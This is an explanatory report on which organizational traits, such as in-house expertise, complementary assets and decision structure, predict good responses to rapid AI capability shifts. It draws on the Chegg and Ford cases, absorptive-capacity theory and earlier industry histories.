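# Which organizational traits predict a good response to rapid AI capability shifts

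## What counts as a good response to a capability shift

When artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities, some organizations change their products, staffing or safeguards in time. Others notice too late, or reorganize around an ability that the systems turn out not to have. Investors, regulators and managers would like to predict how an organization will respond from traits they can observe beforehand, such as its expertise or how it makes decisions. This has become more pressing because AI systems now gain abilities within months, while a hiring plan or a procurement contract can easily take a year.

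Two companies illustrate the opposite mistakes. Chegg, an American company that sells homework help by subscription, faced a real advance. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The following May, Chegg (2023) told investors that it had seen "no noticeable impact" on new accounts early in the year, and then, from March, a surge of student interest in ChatGPT that was slowing the arrival of new customers. Its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, still expected AI to work to Chegg's advantage over time. The shares fell 48% on the warning, and in October 2025 the company cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its staff, as Lutz (2025), in *Chegg's CEO once said he's the 'poster child' for AI shock*, reported. Quarterly revenue, $187.6 million at the start of 2023, had dropped to $46.5 million by the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38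 Million to $40 Million* (2026). (Those quarters fall in different parts of the school year, so the comparison is rough. Against the same quarter of 2025 the drop was 40%.)

Ford erred in the other direction by relying on AI for quality control. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, later admitted that Ford had "mistakenly" expected a high-quality product from "just introducing artificial intelligence" and feeding in the design requirements. Ford then spent three years bringing in 350 veteran engineers to fix the results (Cabili 2026, *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails*).

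### Shifts, traits and responses

A capability shift is a change in what available AI systems can do that happens within months and alters what an organization should do. The organization doesn't have to use the systems itself. Chegg's trouble came from AI tools that its customers could suddenly use. The size of a shift depends on the organization, so ChatGPT's arrival was a large shift for a homework service but hardly one for a gravel quarry. A shift is safety-relevant if it creates or increases a danger, for example by making AI systems better at breaking into computers.

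A trait is a lasting feature of an organization that someone can measure before the shift. A single decision, such as buying software licences, doesn't count. Neither do labels like "agile" and "visionary", which observers tend to apply after they know which organizations succeeded.

An adaptive response is a change in conduct that fits the real size and timing of a shift, judged by later results. This is stricter than the usual definition in management research. *Organizational Adaptation* (Sarta, Durand and Vergne, 2020), a review of 443 articles, defines adaptation as intentional decisions that lead to observable actions aimed at bringing an organization closer to its economic and institutional environment. Chegg would meet that definition in the spring of 2023, because its managers saw a change in their market and acted on it. Since the definition doesn't require the actions to succeed,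 predicting good responses requires a test based on results, which Chegg could fail.

Results depend partly on luck, so one organization's score means little, and a trait has to be judged by the average across many. Results also have to be compared with what was attainable. Perhaps no decision in 2023 would have preserved Chegg's revenue, and the right response was to shrink early or find a buyer. The company then held $1.2 billion in cash and investments and had just committed $150 million to buying back its own shares. By the end of September 2026 it held $43.6 million. It was already the autumn of 2025 when Lutz reported that a strategic review had considered a sale or going private and that Chegg had chosen to stay independent.

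### Four outcomes, and why adoption is a poor stand-in

An advance is either real and relevant to the organization or it is not, and the organization either acts or does not.

| | The organization acts | The organization does not act |
|---|---|---|
| The advance is real and relevant | Adaptive response, if the action fits | Underreaction |
| The advance is unreal or irrelevant | Overreaction | Justified restraint |

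Justified restraint is a good response even though nothing changes. It is hard to observe, because newspapers rarely report that a factory kept its inspectors. Governments can also err by acting too early or too late, a problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma." Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

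Each entry in the table is a specific claim about what AI can do, so one company can appear in several cells. At Ford, the claim that AI could ensure quality without seasoned engineers was wrong. The claim that AI helps seasoned engineers catch defects has held up better, because returning specialists overhauled the tools to flag faults before parts reach the assembly line, and AI remains central to Ford's operations. Chegg's managers accepted, a little late, that students would turn to chatbots. They also believed that language models would enlarge the market for Chegg's own service, but later revenue figures are evidence against this.

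Chegg also shows that a company can adopt AI early and still fail to adapt to it. Rosensweig had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, months before the May 2023 warning and had "quickly reoriented" the company around AI. With OpenAI, Chegg announced CheggMate, a study assistant that combined ChatGPT with Chegg's own data and experts, and it planned a test version within weeks. A survey of AI adoption that spring would have put Chegg near the top. But the shift had changed what students would pay for, and a better study assistant did not bring them back.

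An organization can also adapt without adopting AI. A university can respond to chatbots by moving its essays into a supervised hall, and a bank can respond to voice cloning by no longer accepting a familiar voice on the phone as proof of identity. Surveys of businesses tend to miss these responses because they mostly measure whether a firm uses AI, which is easy to report and count. They also don't show much about whether a firm uses AI wisely.

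### The candidate traits

Eight traits are plausible predictors. Each has a reason in its favour, and for several of them the same feature could plausibly do harm.

- In-house related knowledge: staff who already understand AI or a neighbouring field, and can tell a demonstration from a working tool. Management scholars call the wider ability to recognize, take in and use outside knowledge absorptive capacity.
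- Earlier digital investment. An organization whose records still sit in filing cabinets cannot do much with a system that reads databases.
- Structured management practices, meaning the routine use of targets, monitoring and incentives. A plant that tracks defects every week should discover sooner that a new tool is missing them.
- Who holds decision authority. If the people who notice a change must wait for a distant committee, the response comes late. Fast central authority can equally carry a whole company in the wrong direction.
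- Managers' attention: how much of their time goes to developments outside the organization, and to which ones.
- Complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs besides the technology to profit from it, such as distribution, a brand, data or regulatory approval.
- Size and spare resources. Large organizations can afford trials and survive mistakes, though they also have more to rearrange.
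- The ability to reverse a choice. Short contracts help, as does running the old process beside the new one for a while. At Ford many of the most experienced engineers had left before the company could make use of their knowledge, and replacing that knowledge took years.

By its own account, Chegg had several of these traits in 2023. It had a known brand, more than 150,000 subject experts, billions of pieces of learning content, plenty of cash and a chief executive focused on AI. Chegg might have collapsed faster without them, so one company's experience can settle little about whether such traits help.

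### How researchers could find out

Most of the relevant evidence comes from five kinds of study, and they differ in what they can rule out.

A cross-sectional study compares many organizations at one moment. It might show that firms with data scientists use more AI, but it cannot show whether the data scientists led to the AI use or the firms hired them to run AI they had already bought.

A panel follows the same organizations over time, so researchers can compare each one with its own past. This removes the effect of every difference that stays constant, such as location or industry. That is useful in most research, but here it also removes the lasting traits that researchers want to study. They can instead test whether organizations with a trait changed more after an event with a known date than organizations without it. For example, if error rates fall by eight points in firms with in-house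 specialists and by three points elsewhere, the estimated effect is the five-point difference. This estimate is sound only if both groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

An instrumental variable is an outside influence that alters the trait but can affect the response only through the trait. Suppose firms near an old university are 20 percentage points more likely to employ AI specialists and 5 points more likely to respond well. Dividing 5 by 0.20 gives an estimate that having specialists raises the chance of a good response by 25 points, at least among firms that employ them because the university is close. This estimate assumes that the university affects the response only by making firms more likely to employ specialists. If university towns also have better-informed customers who push firms to respond, the estimate is too high. No calculation on the data can fully rule this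 out, so readers have to judge the argument for the instrument.

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who receives something, so the groups differ beforehand only by accident. This is the strongest design for showing cause, but researchers can randomly assign a training course or a briefing on AI, not a century-old brand or ten thousand employees. Researchers can still test whether large firms gained more from the briefing than small ones, but because firm size was not randomly assigned, that comparison has the same weakness as a cross-sectional study.

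A case report describes what happened in one organization. It can show the order of events and the reasons people gave, which statistics usually miss, but it does not show how many organizations had a different outcome. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, covered companies that cut jobs, found the AI inadequate and hired again, and she noted that the frequency of such reversals "is hard to know". Two of her sources, a staffing firm and a maker of employment tests, sell services to companies that hire.

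Case reports also lose detail when they are retold. The title of Stan (2026), *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*, suggests that Ford had let these engineers go and then called the same ones back. Bussewitz wrote that Ford had "hired or promoted" them, and Cabili described three years of recruitment after many experienced engineers had left. Stan also reported that Ford has since placed first in market researcher JD Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years. The engineers may deserve the credit, but Ford rebuilt its AI tools over the same period, and the two effects can't be separated by looking at a single company.

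### Prediction, cause and the missing failures

A trait can predict a good response without causing it. Suppose hospitals with an AI team handle each capability shift better than hospitals without one. The team may be the reason, or wealthy hospitals may be able to afford both a team and a good response, in which case a poor hospital that hires a team gains nothing. A hospital director deciding whether to fund a team therefore needs to know whether teams cause better responses. A regulator deciding which hospitals to inspect first needs only a reliable predictor, though a predictor that depends on a hidden third factor can stop working when that factor changes.

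Studying only surviving companies produces a different error that can make a worthless trait look valuable. Companies with failed strategies close or change course, so information about those strategies becomes scarce while information about successes accumulates, as the organization theorist Jerker Denrell has described (summarized in Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). Companies also filter their managers this way, promoting those whose risks succeeded and removing the others.

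In a made-up example, 200 firms start with equal profits. Half stake everything on a new AI tool, which doubles profits at 50 of them and bankrupts the other 50. The remaining 100 carry on as before. On average, the bet gains nothing. A researcher who arrives two years later finds only the 150 surviving firms, and each bold one earns twice as much as each cautious one, so boldness looks like the best predictor of success. Books about admired companies and interviews with their executives have this survivorship bias built in.

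### The ideal study

The study that would answer the question starts before the capability shift. Researchers list every organization in some population, record the eight traits for each, and keep counting those that later close or merge. One, two and three years after a shift with a known date, people who do not know the trait scores rate each response by rules the researchers wrote at the start. Several rounds of rating are necessary because a large change often costs money before it brings any in, so an organization in the middle of one would be rated too low early on.

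The study also has to include advances that proved exaggerated. Otherwise, an organization that acts on every announcement would get a perfect mark, and researchers would conclude that whatever trait makes it so eager is a good one, even though it also acts on every false alarm. A useful trait raises the share of real advances that an organization acts on without raising the share of false ones by as much. Measuring that takes more than one shift, which also guards against crediting a trait that happened to suit one technology. Traits measured through a costly survey of management practices should also improve on a simple forecast based on size and industry.

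Very little research on AI comes close to this. One practical obstacle is deciding when a shift happened. ChatGPT has a public release date, yet Chegg saw no effect on new accounts until about four months later, and many other abilities have arrived gradually, with no obvious start date. Other obstacles predate AI. Sarta and colleagues identified eleven difficulties that had hampered fifty years of research on how organizations adapt. Researchers can observe the whole course of events, including bankruptcies, for past technologies, but those differ in kind from AI, which has only a few years of results so far.

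## Theory: why prior knowledge should help an organization respond

Of the candidate traits, related in-house knowledge has the most developed theory behind it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to recognize, take in and use outside knowledge depends largely on what the firm already knows. If they are right, an investor can partly predict how a firm will handle the next AI advance from what its staff understand today.

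An organization can fail at any one part of the definition. The managers of a publishing house may never notice that language models have become good at translation. Or they may notice, but employ nobody who can tell a good machine translation from a merely fluent one. Or an editor may be able to tell the difference, but the house keeps commissioning translations as before.

### From one person's learning to a firm's

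Cohen and Levinthal started from a point in psychology, that people remember new ideas by linking them to ideas they already hold. The more someone knows about a subject, the more they learn from the next lesson in it. In one experiment Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP. Brief exposure isn't enough, because learners have to practise one kind of problem until they can solve it reliably before the skill carries over to the next.

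The prior knowledge also has to be varied. When an organization can't predict which field the next useful idea will come from, a mixed background raises the chance that its people already know something related to it. Long practice at a single activity makes a firm efficient at it, but can also narrow what its people know.

A firm's capacity depends on how well knowledge moves between its employees as well as on their individual capacities. Many firms rely on gatekeepers, people who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. Gatekeepers help most when the outside knowledge is far from what the staff know, but their colleagues still need enough background to follow the translation. Cohen and Levinthal also thought that relying on a single gatekeeper works poorly when technology changes quickly and unpredictably, because one person may not know who in the firm needs a piece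 of news. They preferred to expose a broad range of employees to outside developments. AI fits that description well, because a new ability may matter to the legal department and the warehouse but hardly at all to the research laboratory. By this reasoning, appointing one head of AI and leaving the subject to that person is the weaker design.

Colleagues who share a specialized language communicate easily with each other, but they can stop taking in ideas from everyone else. Cohen and Levinthal connect this to a finding that project teams talked less with outsiders the longer their members had worked together. So a firm needs people whose knowledge overlaps somewhat but also differs a good deal.

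According to Cohen and Levinthal, a firm can buy only some of the knowledge it lacks by hiring, engaging consultants or acquiring another company, because newcomers don't know the firm's products, routines and people, and they take a long time to fit in. Ford spent three years recruiting engineers, which is consistent with this, though the knowledge it lacked was about cars rather than AI.

### Why capacity accumulates, and how firms get locked out

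Because learning builds on earlier learning, a firm that develops some capacity in a field this year can develop more next year at lower cost. It also gets better at forecasting, which matters even more for capability shifts. People with related expertise can interpret the early, half-convincing results that come before a technology works, so they can judge its eventual worth more accurately. Cohen and Levinthal made this argument in 1990 and returned to it in a 1994 paper, *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm*. Better forecasts should make a firm less likely to fall for hype or dismiss real advances, whereas faster learning alone might lead it to chase every announcement faster.

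The same two mechanisms can work against a firm that invests too little at the start. For example, two hypothetical insurers each try an AI tool for reading accident reports and find it useless. One keeps two employees testing every new release, and in the third year they see the share of misread reports fall from 30% to 3%. The other stops testing. Its managers keep their first-year opinion, and a newspaper article about the improvement looks to them like the advertising they remember. By the time they change their minds, they have no trained staff, and catching up costs more than keeping up would have. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout and stress that it can result from sensible decisions. Once a firm is far enough behind, staying out may be its cheapest course, even after a major advance.

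Capacity also affects when a firm starts looking for alternatives. High-capacity firms tend to set their goals by what the technology makes possible, so they act while business is still good. Low-capacity firms wait until profits or market share disappoint them. A firm that waits may survive a change that takes twenty years, but it has much less time to respond to one that takes six months.

Cohen and Levinthal state that prior research matters more in fields where new findings build on old ones, and the lockout argument depends on this condition. If each generation of AI tools makes the skills needed for the previous one unnecessary, a latecomer misses less by skipping a few generations.

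### The formula, and what it leaves out

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already proposed that firms invest in research and development (R&D) partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, restates their model in a form that, with simpler letters, reads:

z = M + g(sR + T)

Here z is the knowledge a firm gains in a period, M is its own research, and R is its rivals' research. The share of rivals' research that leaks out is s, and T is useful knowledge from outside the industry. The firm's absorptive capacity, g, is the fraction of the leaked research and outside-industry knowledge that it uses. Both s and g are between 0 and 1.

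For illustration, suppose s = 0.5, R = 10 and T = 5, so the outside pool is 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10. If an outside advance then raises T to 25, the pool grows to 30.

| | Own research (M) | Capacity (g) | New knowledge when T = 5 | New knowledge when T = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 4 | 0.6 | 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 | 4 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 |
| Firm B | 1 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 |

The gap between the firms grows from 8 to 18, although neither of them has done anything differently.

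In the full model, g rises with M at a diminishing rate and falls when the outside knowledge is harder to learn. One more unit of research therefore adds to new knowledge both directly and by raising the firm's capacity to use outside knowledge. The total gain is 1 + g′(M)(sR + T), where g′(M) is the increase in capacity from the extra unit and sR + T is the pool of outside knowledge. If g′(M) is 0.05, the gain is 1.5 when the pool is 10 and 2.5 when it is 30. A firm that expects rapid outside progress thus has a stronger reason to build its own understanding first. Cohen and Levinthal also found that leaks can encourage research in this model, because a firm needs its own research to make use of everyone else's. This contradicted the usual view in economics that leaks discourage research by letting rivals copy it.

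The gap is less certain to widen than the table suggests. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* (2015), apply the idea to whole countries and agree that laggards with little capacity may fall further behind. When capacity is very low, more outside knowledge may not even give them a reason to build more. But they also cite an older idea, the advantage of backwardness, which holds that whoever is far behind makes a larger leap each time they catch up. An office that goes straight from paper files to a good AI system may gain more than one that already had decent software.

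Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, also object that a firm's capacity in the model depends only on its own research, so firm A uses 60% of the outside pool however large the pool becomes. But employees have limited time, so A's share might fall as the pool grows. If it fell to 40% when the pool tripled, A would end with 16 rather than 22.

Another gap in the formula is that it can represent underreaction but not overreaction, because every term counts knowledge that is true and useful. A supplier's claim about an ability that its product lacks adds nothing to T, yet a firm can still spend a year reorganizing around it. The case for expertise as a protection against hype therefore depends entirely on the argument about prediction.

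### Revisions: from learning to changing

Later scholars thought the original definition moved too quickly from understanding something to profiting from it. In 2002 Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into four abilities (summarized in Pedota 2026, *Minds and Machines*). A firm's potential capacity is its ability to acquire and assimilate knowledge, and its realized capacity is its ability to transform and exploit that knowledge. The distinction is useful for prediction because a firm can have high potential capacity and low realized capacity. For example, a count of researchers would greatly overrate a bank whose research group publishes on machine learning while its branches work as they did ten years ago.

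Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin replied in 2007 that transformation need not follow assimilation. People in a firm can take in some new knowledge as it is because it fits the way they already think, but other knowledge makes sense only after they change how they think. Chegg's managers, for instance, quickly fitted ChatGPT into their existing business, but the idea that students might stop paying Chegg altogether was harder to take in. On this view, prior knowledge speeds up learning along familiar lines but can make an unfamiliar conclusion harder to accept. This is one reason established firms have struggled with competence-destroying technologies, which make their existing skills obsolete.

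The economist David Teece's broader framework, dynamic capabilities, describes how firms rearrange their resources as conditions change. It divides this into sensing opportunities and threats, seizing them by committing money and choosing a business model, and transforming the firm's assets and structure. Absorptive capacity mostly helps with sensing. Seizing and transforming depend at least as much on other traits, such as spare cash and who has the authority to close a product line. So even if Cohen and Levinthal were entirely right, expertise alone would not fully predict how well a firm responds.

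### What the tests measured

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe firms responding to a new technology, so they tested their theory indirectly. If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. They combined data on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms from 1975 to 1977 with a survey in which R&D managers rated how relevant various sciences were to progress in their industry. Basic science is usually harder for a firm to use than applied science, because it isn't tailored to the firm's needs.

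The results mostly fit the theory. Greater relevance of basic science was associated with more R&D relative to sales, while greater relevance of applied science was not (the estimated effects were 0.189 and −0.080). Firms also did more R&D when relevant knowledge came from universities than when it came from equipment suppliers, whose knowledge is closer to ready to use. Computer science, the field in the study closest to AI, was the exception. It was classed as applied, but its results resembled those of a basic science. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that this was because the field moves fast and keeping up takes more staff.

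Still, these tests measured spending. They show that firms behaved as if learning mattered, but not whether the firms that spent more then responded better. The data also had no direct measure of how hard the learning was.

Later studies looked at results. Becker and Peters, in *Technological Opportunities, Absorptive Capacities, and Innovation*, found that German manufacturers with in-house capacity, in fields where science mattered, earned a larger share of sales from new and improved products and were more likely to register patents. Leahy and Neary cite further support from industries in thirteen countries and from pharmaceutical companies. *The role of firm capabilities and industry in the knowledge spillover*, a study of 15,259 innovative British firms between 2002 and 2014, found that the ability to assimilate knowledge was critical for benefiting from what nearby firms know. It had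 only 19,220 yearly observations, about 1.3 per firm, so it mostly compares different firms and provides little evidence of how any one of them changed.

In 2018, Zou, Ertug and George published a meta-analysis of absorptive capacity, pooling the results of many studies to get a steadier estimate than any single study gives. They found that absorptive capacity strongly predicted innovation and knowledge transfer, and was linked to financial performance through those two. This is good evidence that the idea has some basis in fact. But innovating more is not the same as responding well to a particular shift, and pooling studies doesn't correct a weakness that most of them share.

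One such weakness is that researchers have often used R&D spending to measure capacity, because companies report it. This measure misses employees who learned on the job, and most city councils and schools have no R&D budget. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003), in *Absorptive Capacity*, also describe a study of computer modem makers in which performance in developing new products rose with R&D intensity only up to a point. A paper listed by SSTI proposes four other indicators, including a firm's internal knowledge base and its cooperation with others. *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a review published twenty years after the 1990 paper, found that researchers had concentrated on tangible outcomes and relatively neglected individual employees and the design of the organization. Those neglected factors are the ones a manager could most easily change.

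The other weakness is circularity. If researchers recognize absorptive capacity by its effects, they can't use it to explain those effects. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022) has this problem. Its estimates suggest that mainly established firms benefit from knowledge produced by their neighbours, and it concludes that even established firms without R&D must have invested in absorptive capacity. That may well be true, and it would be another reason to distrust R&D spending as a measure, but the evidence for the capacity is the benefit itself. Surveys that ask managers whether their company quickly spots and uses new technology have a similar problem, since the managers of a company that has just done well will probably say yes.

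### When the AI system comes ready-made

Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms that developed their own products and processes. Most organizations now get AI from vendors. They subscribe to a chatbot, or a supplier adds AI to software they already use, and nobody on their staff has trained a model.

There is a good argument that in-house knowledge matters much less when outside knowledge is easy to use, and part of it comes from Cohen and Levinthal. They note that in the extreme case, where anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, a firm's own research has no effect on its capacity to absorb that knowledge. They also expected an innovation to spread faster when it comes fully built into equipment than when users must supply their own expertise.

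Dreyfus's version of the model shows how much an outside advance could narrow the gap between firms when it arrives in a form the weaker firm can use. Dreyfus sets capacity at g = 1 − e^(−M/d), where d is the difficulty of learning. The two firms from the table have M = 4 and M = 1, with an outside pool of 30. If d is 4, their capacities are 0.63 and 0.22, and they gain about 23 and 8. If an easier-to-use product cuts d to 0.25, both capacities come close to 1, and they gain about 34 and 30. Firm A's lead shrinks from 15 to less than 4.

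AI makes it easier to get an output, but someone still has to know whether the output is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two accounting firms rent the same system, which drafts 1,000 tax letters a month and makes a serious mistake in 40 of them. Reviewers miss 4 of the bad letters at one firm and 30 at the other. A survey of AI adoption would record no difference between the firms.

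If the next version makes mistakes in only 1% of letters, the firms let through 1 and about 8 faulty letters, and expert review is worth much less than before. So for a fixed task, better AI reduces the advantage of expertise. Expertise stays valuable because organizations tend to give a better system harder work, and somebody must decide when the new version is ready for it. A firm that never measured its error rate cannot notice that the rate has fallen. It may go on checking every letter for years, or it may stop checking one version too early. This is the lockout problem again, except that the firm has neglected judging output rather than doing research.

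Pedota reaches a similar conclusion in rethinking absorptive capacity for AI. He argues that the theory has always assumed that only people learn on a firm's behalf, whereas AI can find patterns in data without prior knowledge of the subject. He therefore adds a firm's accumulated data to its knowledge base. He also argues that AI can store know-how that experienced staff find hard to put into words, so it can remain after they leave. This might have helped Ford keep its veterans' know-how.

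Pedota's most relevant addition is what he calls cognitive duality, the ability to combine knowledge of the subject with knowledge of AI. Subject experts notice odd results and changed conditions, and AI experts know what the system can do and how to adjust it. One person may have both kinds of knowledge, but more often they are split among people who work closely together. His evidence is 40 interviews at eight small and medium-sized Italian firms. A technology chief at one firm warned that a company should be most careful once it has begun to trust an algorithm, because the algorithm can misinterpret a change in the company's circumstances. An innovation head at another said that in ten years they had not met a deep-learning specialist who understood a business problem well enough to produce a disruptive innovation, and that subject experts often couldn't explain what they needed.

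In Pedota's account, staff are supposed to doubt the system when conditions change, but also to trust it enough to doubt their own habits. It is hard to judge which is right on a given day, and the account doesn't fully settle this tension.

The interviews can't show that cognitive duality leads to better responses. All eight firms sell AI as well as use it, and Pedota neither measured results nor compared these firms with others that lacked the trait. His points about data probably carry over least to organizations that rent a general-purpose system, since it was trained mostly on the supplier's data. The need for people who can judge the system's output should carry over better, because it doesn't depend on who built the system.

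Pedota suggests that future researchers measure the new abilities with indicators such as the share of data scientists on staff or the number of AI patents. Those would suit firms that build AI, but a law firm that uses AI built by others would score close to zero on both, even if its lawyers were good at spotting false citations. A more direct test would give employees a batch of AI outputs from their own field, some with planted errors, and record how many errors they catch and how many sound outputs they wrongly reject. An organization could run this test before any shift, so the score would not depend on later outcomes. The test would measure whether employees can judge AI output, but not whether the people with authority would listen to them.

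## Industry histories: how established firms met earlier technologies

Even when employees judge a new tool well, their organization may not act on their judgment. Histories of older technologies show what organizations did. Much of this research is about incumbents, the firms already established in an industry when a new technology arrives. Some lose their market to newcomers while others adopt the technology and survive, and researchers have proposed several traits to explain the difference.

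### Technologies that make old skills obsolete

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson argued in 1986 that a new technology's effect on established firms depends on how it changes the value of their existing skills. A competence-enhancing technology builds on those skills, so it should strengthen the leading firms. A competence-destroying technology requires new skills and knowledge to develop and make the product, so experience is of little use, and new firms should enter while older ones leave.

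They compared these predictions with the histories of American cement makers, airlines and manufacturers of minicomputers (machines smaller than a mainframe but too big for a desk). The three histories cover 165 years in total but contain only eight major technological breaks (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005, *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*). New firms tended to start the competence-destroying changes and established firms the competence-enhancing ones. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, the evidence supported the basic hypotheses, but the airlines never went through a competence-destroying change.

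Jets improved the airlines' business but upset the established aircraft manufacturers. The airlines bought their jets, and although they had to retrain pilots and mechanics, their routes and ticket offices stayed useful. The established manufacturers understood that they would need expertise in jet engines, but not how these would change the interactions between the engine and the rest of the plane. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes how that failure helped Boeing rise to the top of the industry. Most organizations buy their AI, which makes them look more like the airlines. Chegg also bought its AI, from OpenAI, but its customers could use the same technology without Chegg, whereas airline passengers still needed an airline.

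Tushman and Anderson wrote that such breaks are "only known in retrospect." This limits their theory's use in forecasting, since a firm needs to know which kind of change it faces before the outcome is clear.

### Expert firms that misread a modest change

The most experienced firms did not do best in the market for photolithographic aligners, even though related knowledge might be expected to help a firm respond. These machines help make computer chips by shining light through a mask to transfer its pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Henderson and Clark collected the costs and sales of every aligner development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people who had worked in the industry or watched it.

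The industry switched to a new type of aligner four times in that period, and each time the leading firm lost its position. Perkin-Elmer made 78% of sales of one type, called scanners, but only 10% of sales of the first-generation steppers that came next. GCA led that generation with 55% of sales but made only 12% of second-generation sales. The optical principles hardly changed during these years, and in nearly every case the established firm had invested heavily in the new type.

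Henderson and Clark explain this by separating knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components work together, which they call architectural knowledge. Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. For this company, a better motor is an incremental improvement, and central air conditioning is an obviously radical change. A small portable fan is harder to recognize as a challenge. It has the same blade, motor and controls, but they now sit close together in the room, so their size, weight and airflow affect each other in new ways.

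Kasper Instruments made this mistake with the proximity aligner. Kasper was small and profitable, and by 1973 it supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. Contact can damage the mask, so a proximity aligner holds it a tiny distance away. The mechanism that sets this gap matters in a contact aligner only while the operator lines up the mask and wafer, but in a proximity aligner it must keep the mask at precisely the right height and parallel to the wafer during the exposure. Kasper slightly modified its old mechanism and sold the result as an extension of its existing line.

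When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed most of the trouble on errors in their own processing, which had been the usual cause with its contact machines. When Canon brought out a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism, a Kasper team examined it and dismissed it as "merely a copy" of Kasper's own. The team had judged it by Kasper's criteria for contact aligners and didn't consider the gap mechanism important. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA later made the same judgment about the Nikon machine that displaced it.

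Henderson and Clark argue that a firm stores its architectural knowledge in habits, such as which departments talk to each other, which complaints count as serious and which solutions engineers try first. These habits save time as long as the product's basic design stays the same. GCA had organized its engineers by component, so when Nikon changed how the optics fitted with the rest of the machine, few people at GCA were responsible for understanding the change. Henderson and Clark suggest that firms may have to deliberately manage how they learn about such changes, and that the popularity of cross-departmental teams may be a response to this problem.

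Economists had a different explanation of why newcomers win. An incumbent's radical product may take sales from its existing one, so the incumbent has less reason to invest than a newcomer does. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, tested both explanations on the aligner makers. As the economists predicted, established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements. But their research was significantly less productive than newcomers' when they tried to exploit radical change. Some of the firms that later lost were among the biggest spenders on research.

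The evidence comes from one small industry, and interviewees were recalling projects whose results they already knew. Henderson and Clark asked participants to correct the written histories, which would catch wrong dates but not hindsight bias. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and it changed its top managers several times in the late 1970s. Even so, this is good evidence that expertise in the old product can slow a firm's recognition of the new one.

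Something similar could happen with AI outside manufacturing. Suppose a law firm uses a language model to draft contracts faster, and its partners see the model as a better component in a familiar process. Meanwhile, some clients have started drafting their own contracts and want to pay only for a review, which changes how lawyers and clients divide the work and what the firm charges for. If the partners track hours saved per draft, they may not notice this change until the work stops coming in.

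### Assets that newcomers need

A firm can fall behind in technology and still prosper if newcomers need something it owns, such as its factories or its repair service. David Teece set out this idea of complementary assets in 1986. EMI invented the CAT scanner, for example, but lost the market to GE Medical Systems, which had a strong reputation among hospitals for quality and service.

Some complementary assets are generic, like ordinary factory equipment that anyone can buy. Specialized assets are tied to a particular kind of product and usually take years to build. In *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, Tripsas (1997) followed the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, through three complete changes of technology. Established firms invested in the new machines but often built inferior ones. They still kept their market position through most of the upheaval, largely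 because customers continued to want their typefaces and service.

Rothaermel and Hill tested the idea in four American industries with data from 1972 to 1997. They judged that each industry had experienced one competence-destroying technology in that time, and that two of the four technologies needed specialized assets. For each industry they fitted a trend to the incumbents' financial returns and searched for a date at which the trend changed direction.

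| Industry and new technology | What sellers of the new technology needed | Date of the change | Incumbents' returns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers: the personal computer | Generic: retailers and resellers | 1983 | Fell |
| Steel: the electric arc furnace, which melts scrap | Generic: independent steel resellers | 1981 | Fell |
| Drugs: biotechnology | Specialized: regulatory expertise and large sales forces | 1985 or 1986 | Rose |
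| Telephones: wireless | Specialized: switching networks | 1985 or 1988 | Rose |

(Two dates appear where return on equity and return on assets gave different answers.)

The industries also differed in how much newcomers and incumbents cooperated. After the new technology arrived, drug companies made an average of 78 alliances a year and telephone companies 53, compared with 5 for computer companies and 6 for steelmakers. The start-up Genentech developed a genetically engineered human insulin, and the established firm Eli Lilly took it through clinical trials and sold it. By the end of the period, incumbents marketed seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs, although they had developed none of them. In steel, by contrast, small mills using the new furnace could sell through existing resellers, and they grew from nothing to half of the American market in about thirty years.

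Rothaermel and Hill also looked at two firm traits, cash and R&D spending, each measured a year before the returns it was meant to explain. Cash helped more in computers and steel, where newcomers didn't need partners and an incumbent that wanted the technology might have to buy a newcomer outright. R&D spending helped more in drugs and telephones, presumably because newcomers prefer partners who understand their work. The R&D result held for both measures of returns, but the cash result was clear only for return on equity. The R&D result fits the theory of absorptive capacity better than Henderson's findings do, because a firm's own research helps when outsiders have a reason to share theirs.

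These conclusions come from comparing two pairs of industries, and other events happened at the same time. The American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984. Drug companies kept improving their traditional chemical medicines, and Rothaermel and Hill could not separate that gain from the effect of biotechnology. They also classified the assets themselves, from written accounts, when the outcomes in all four industries were already known. As with other panels, their estimates are of little help in judging lasting differences between firms.

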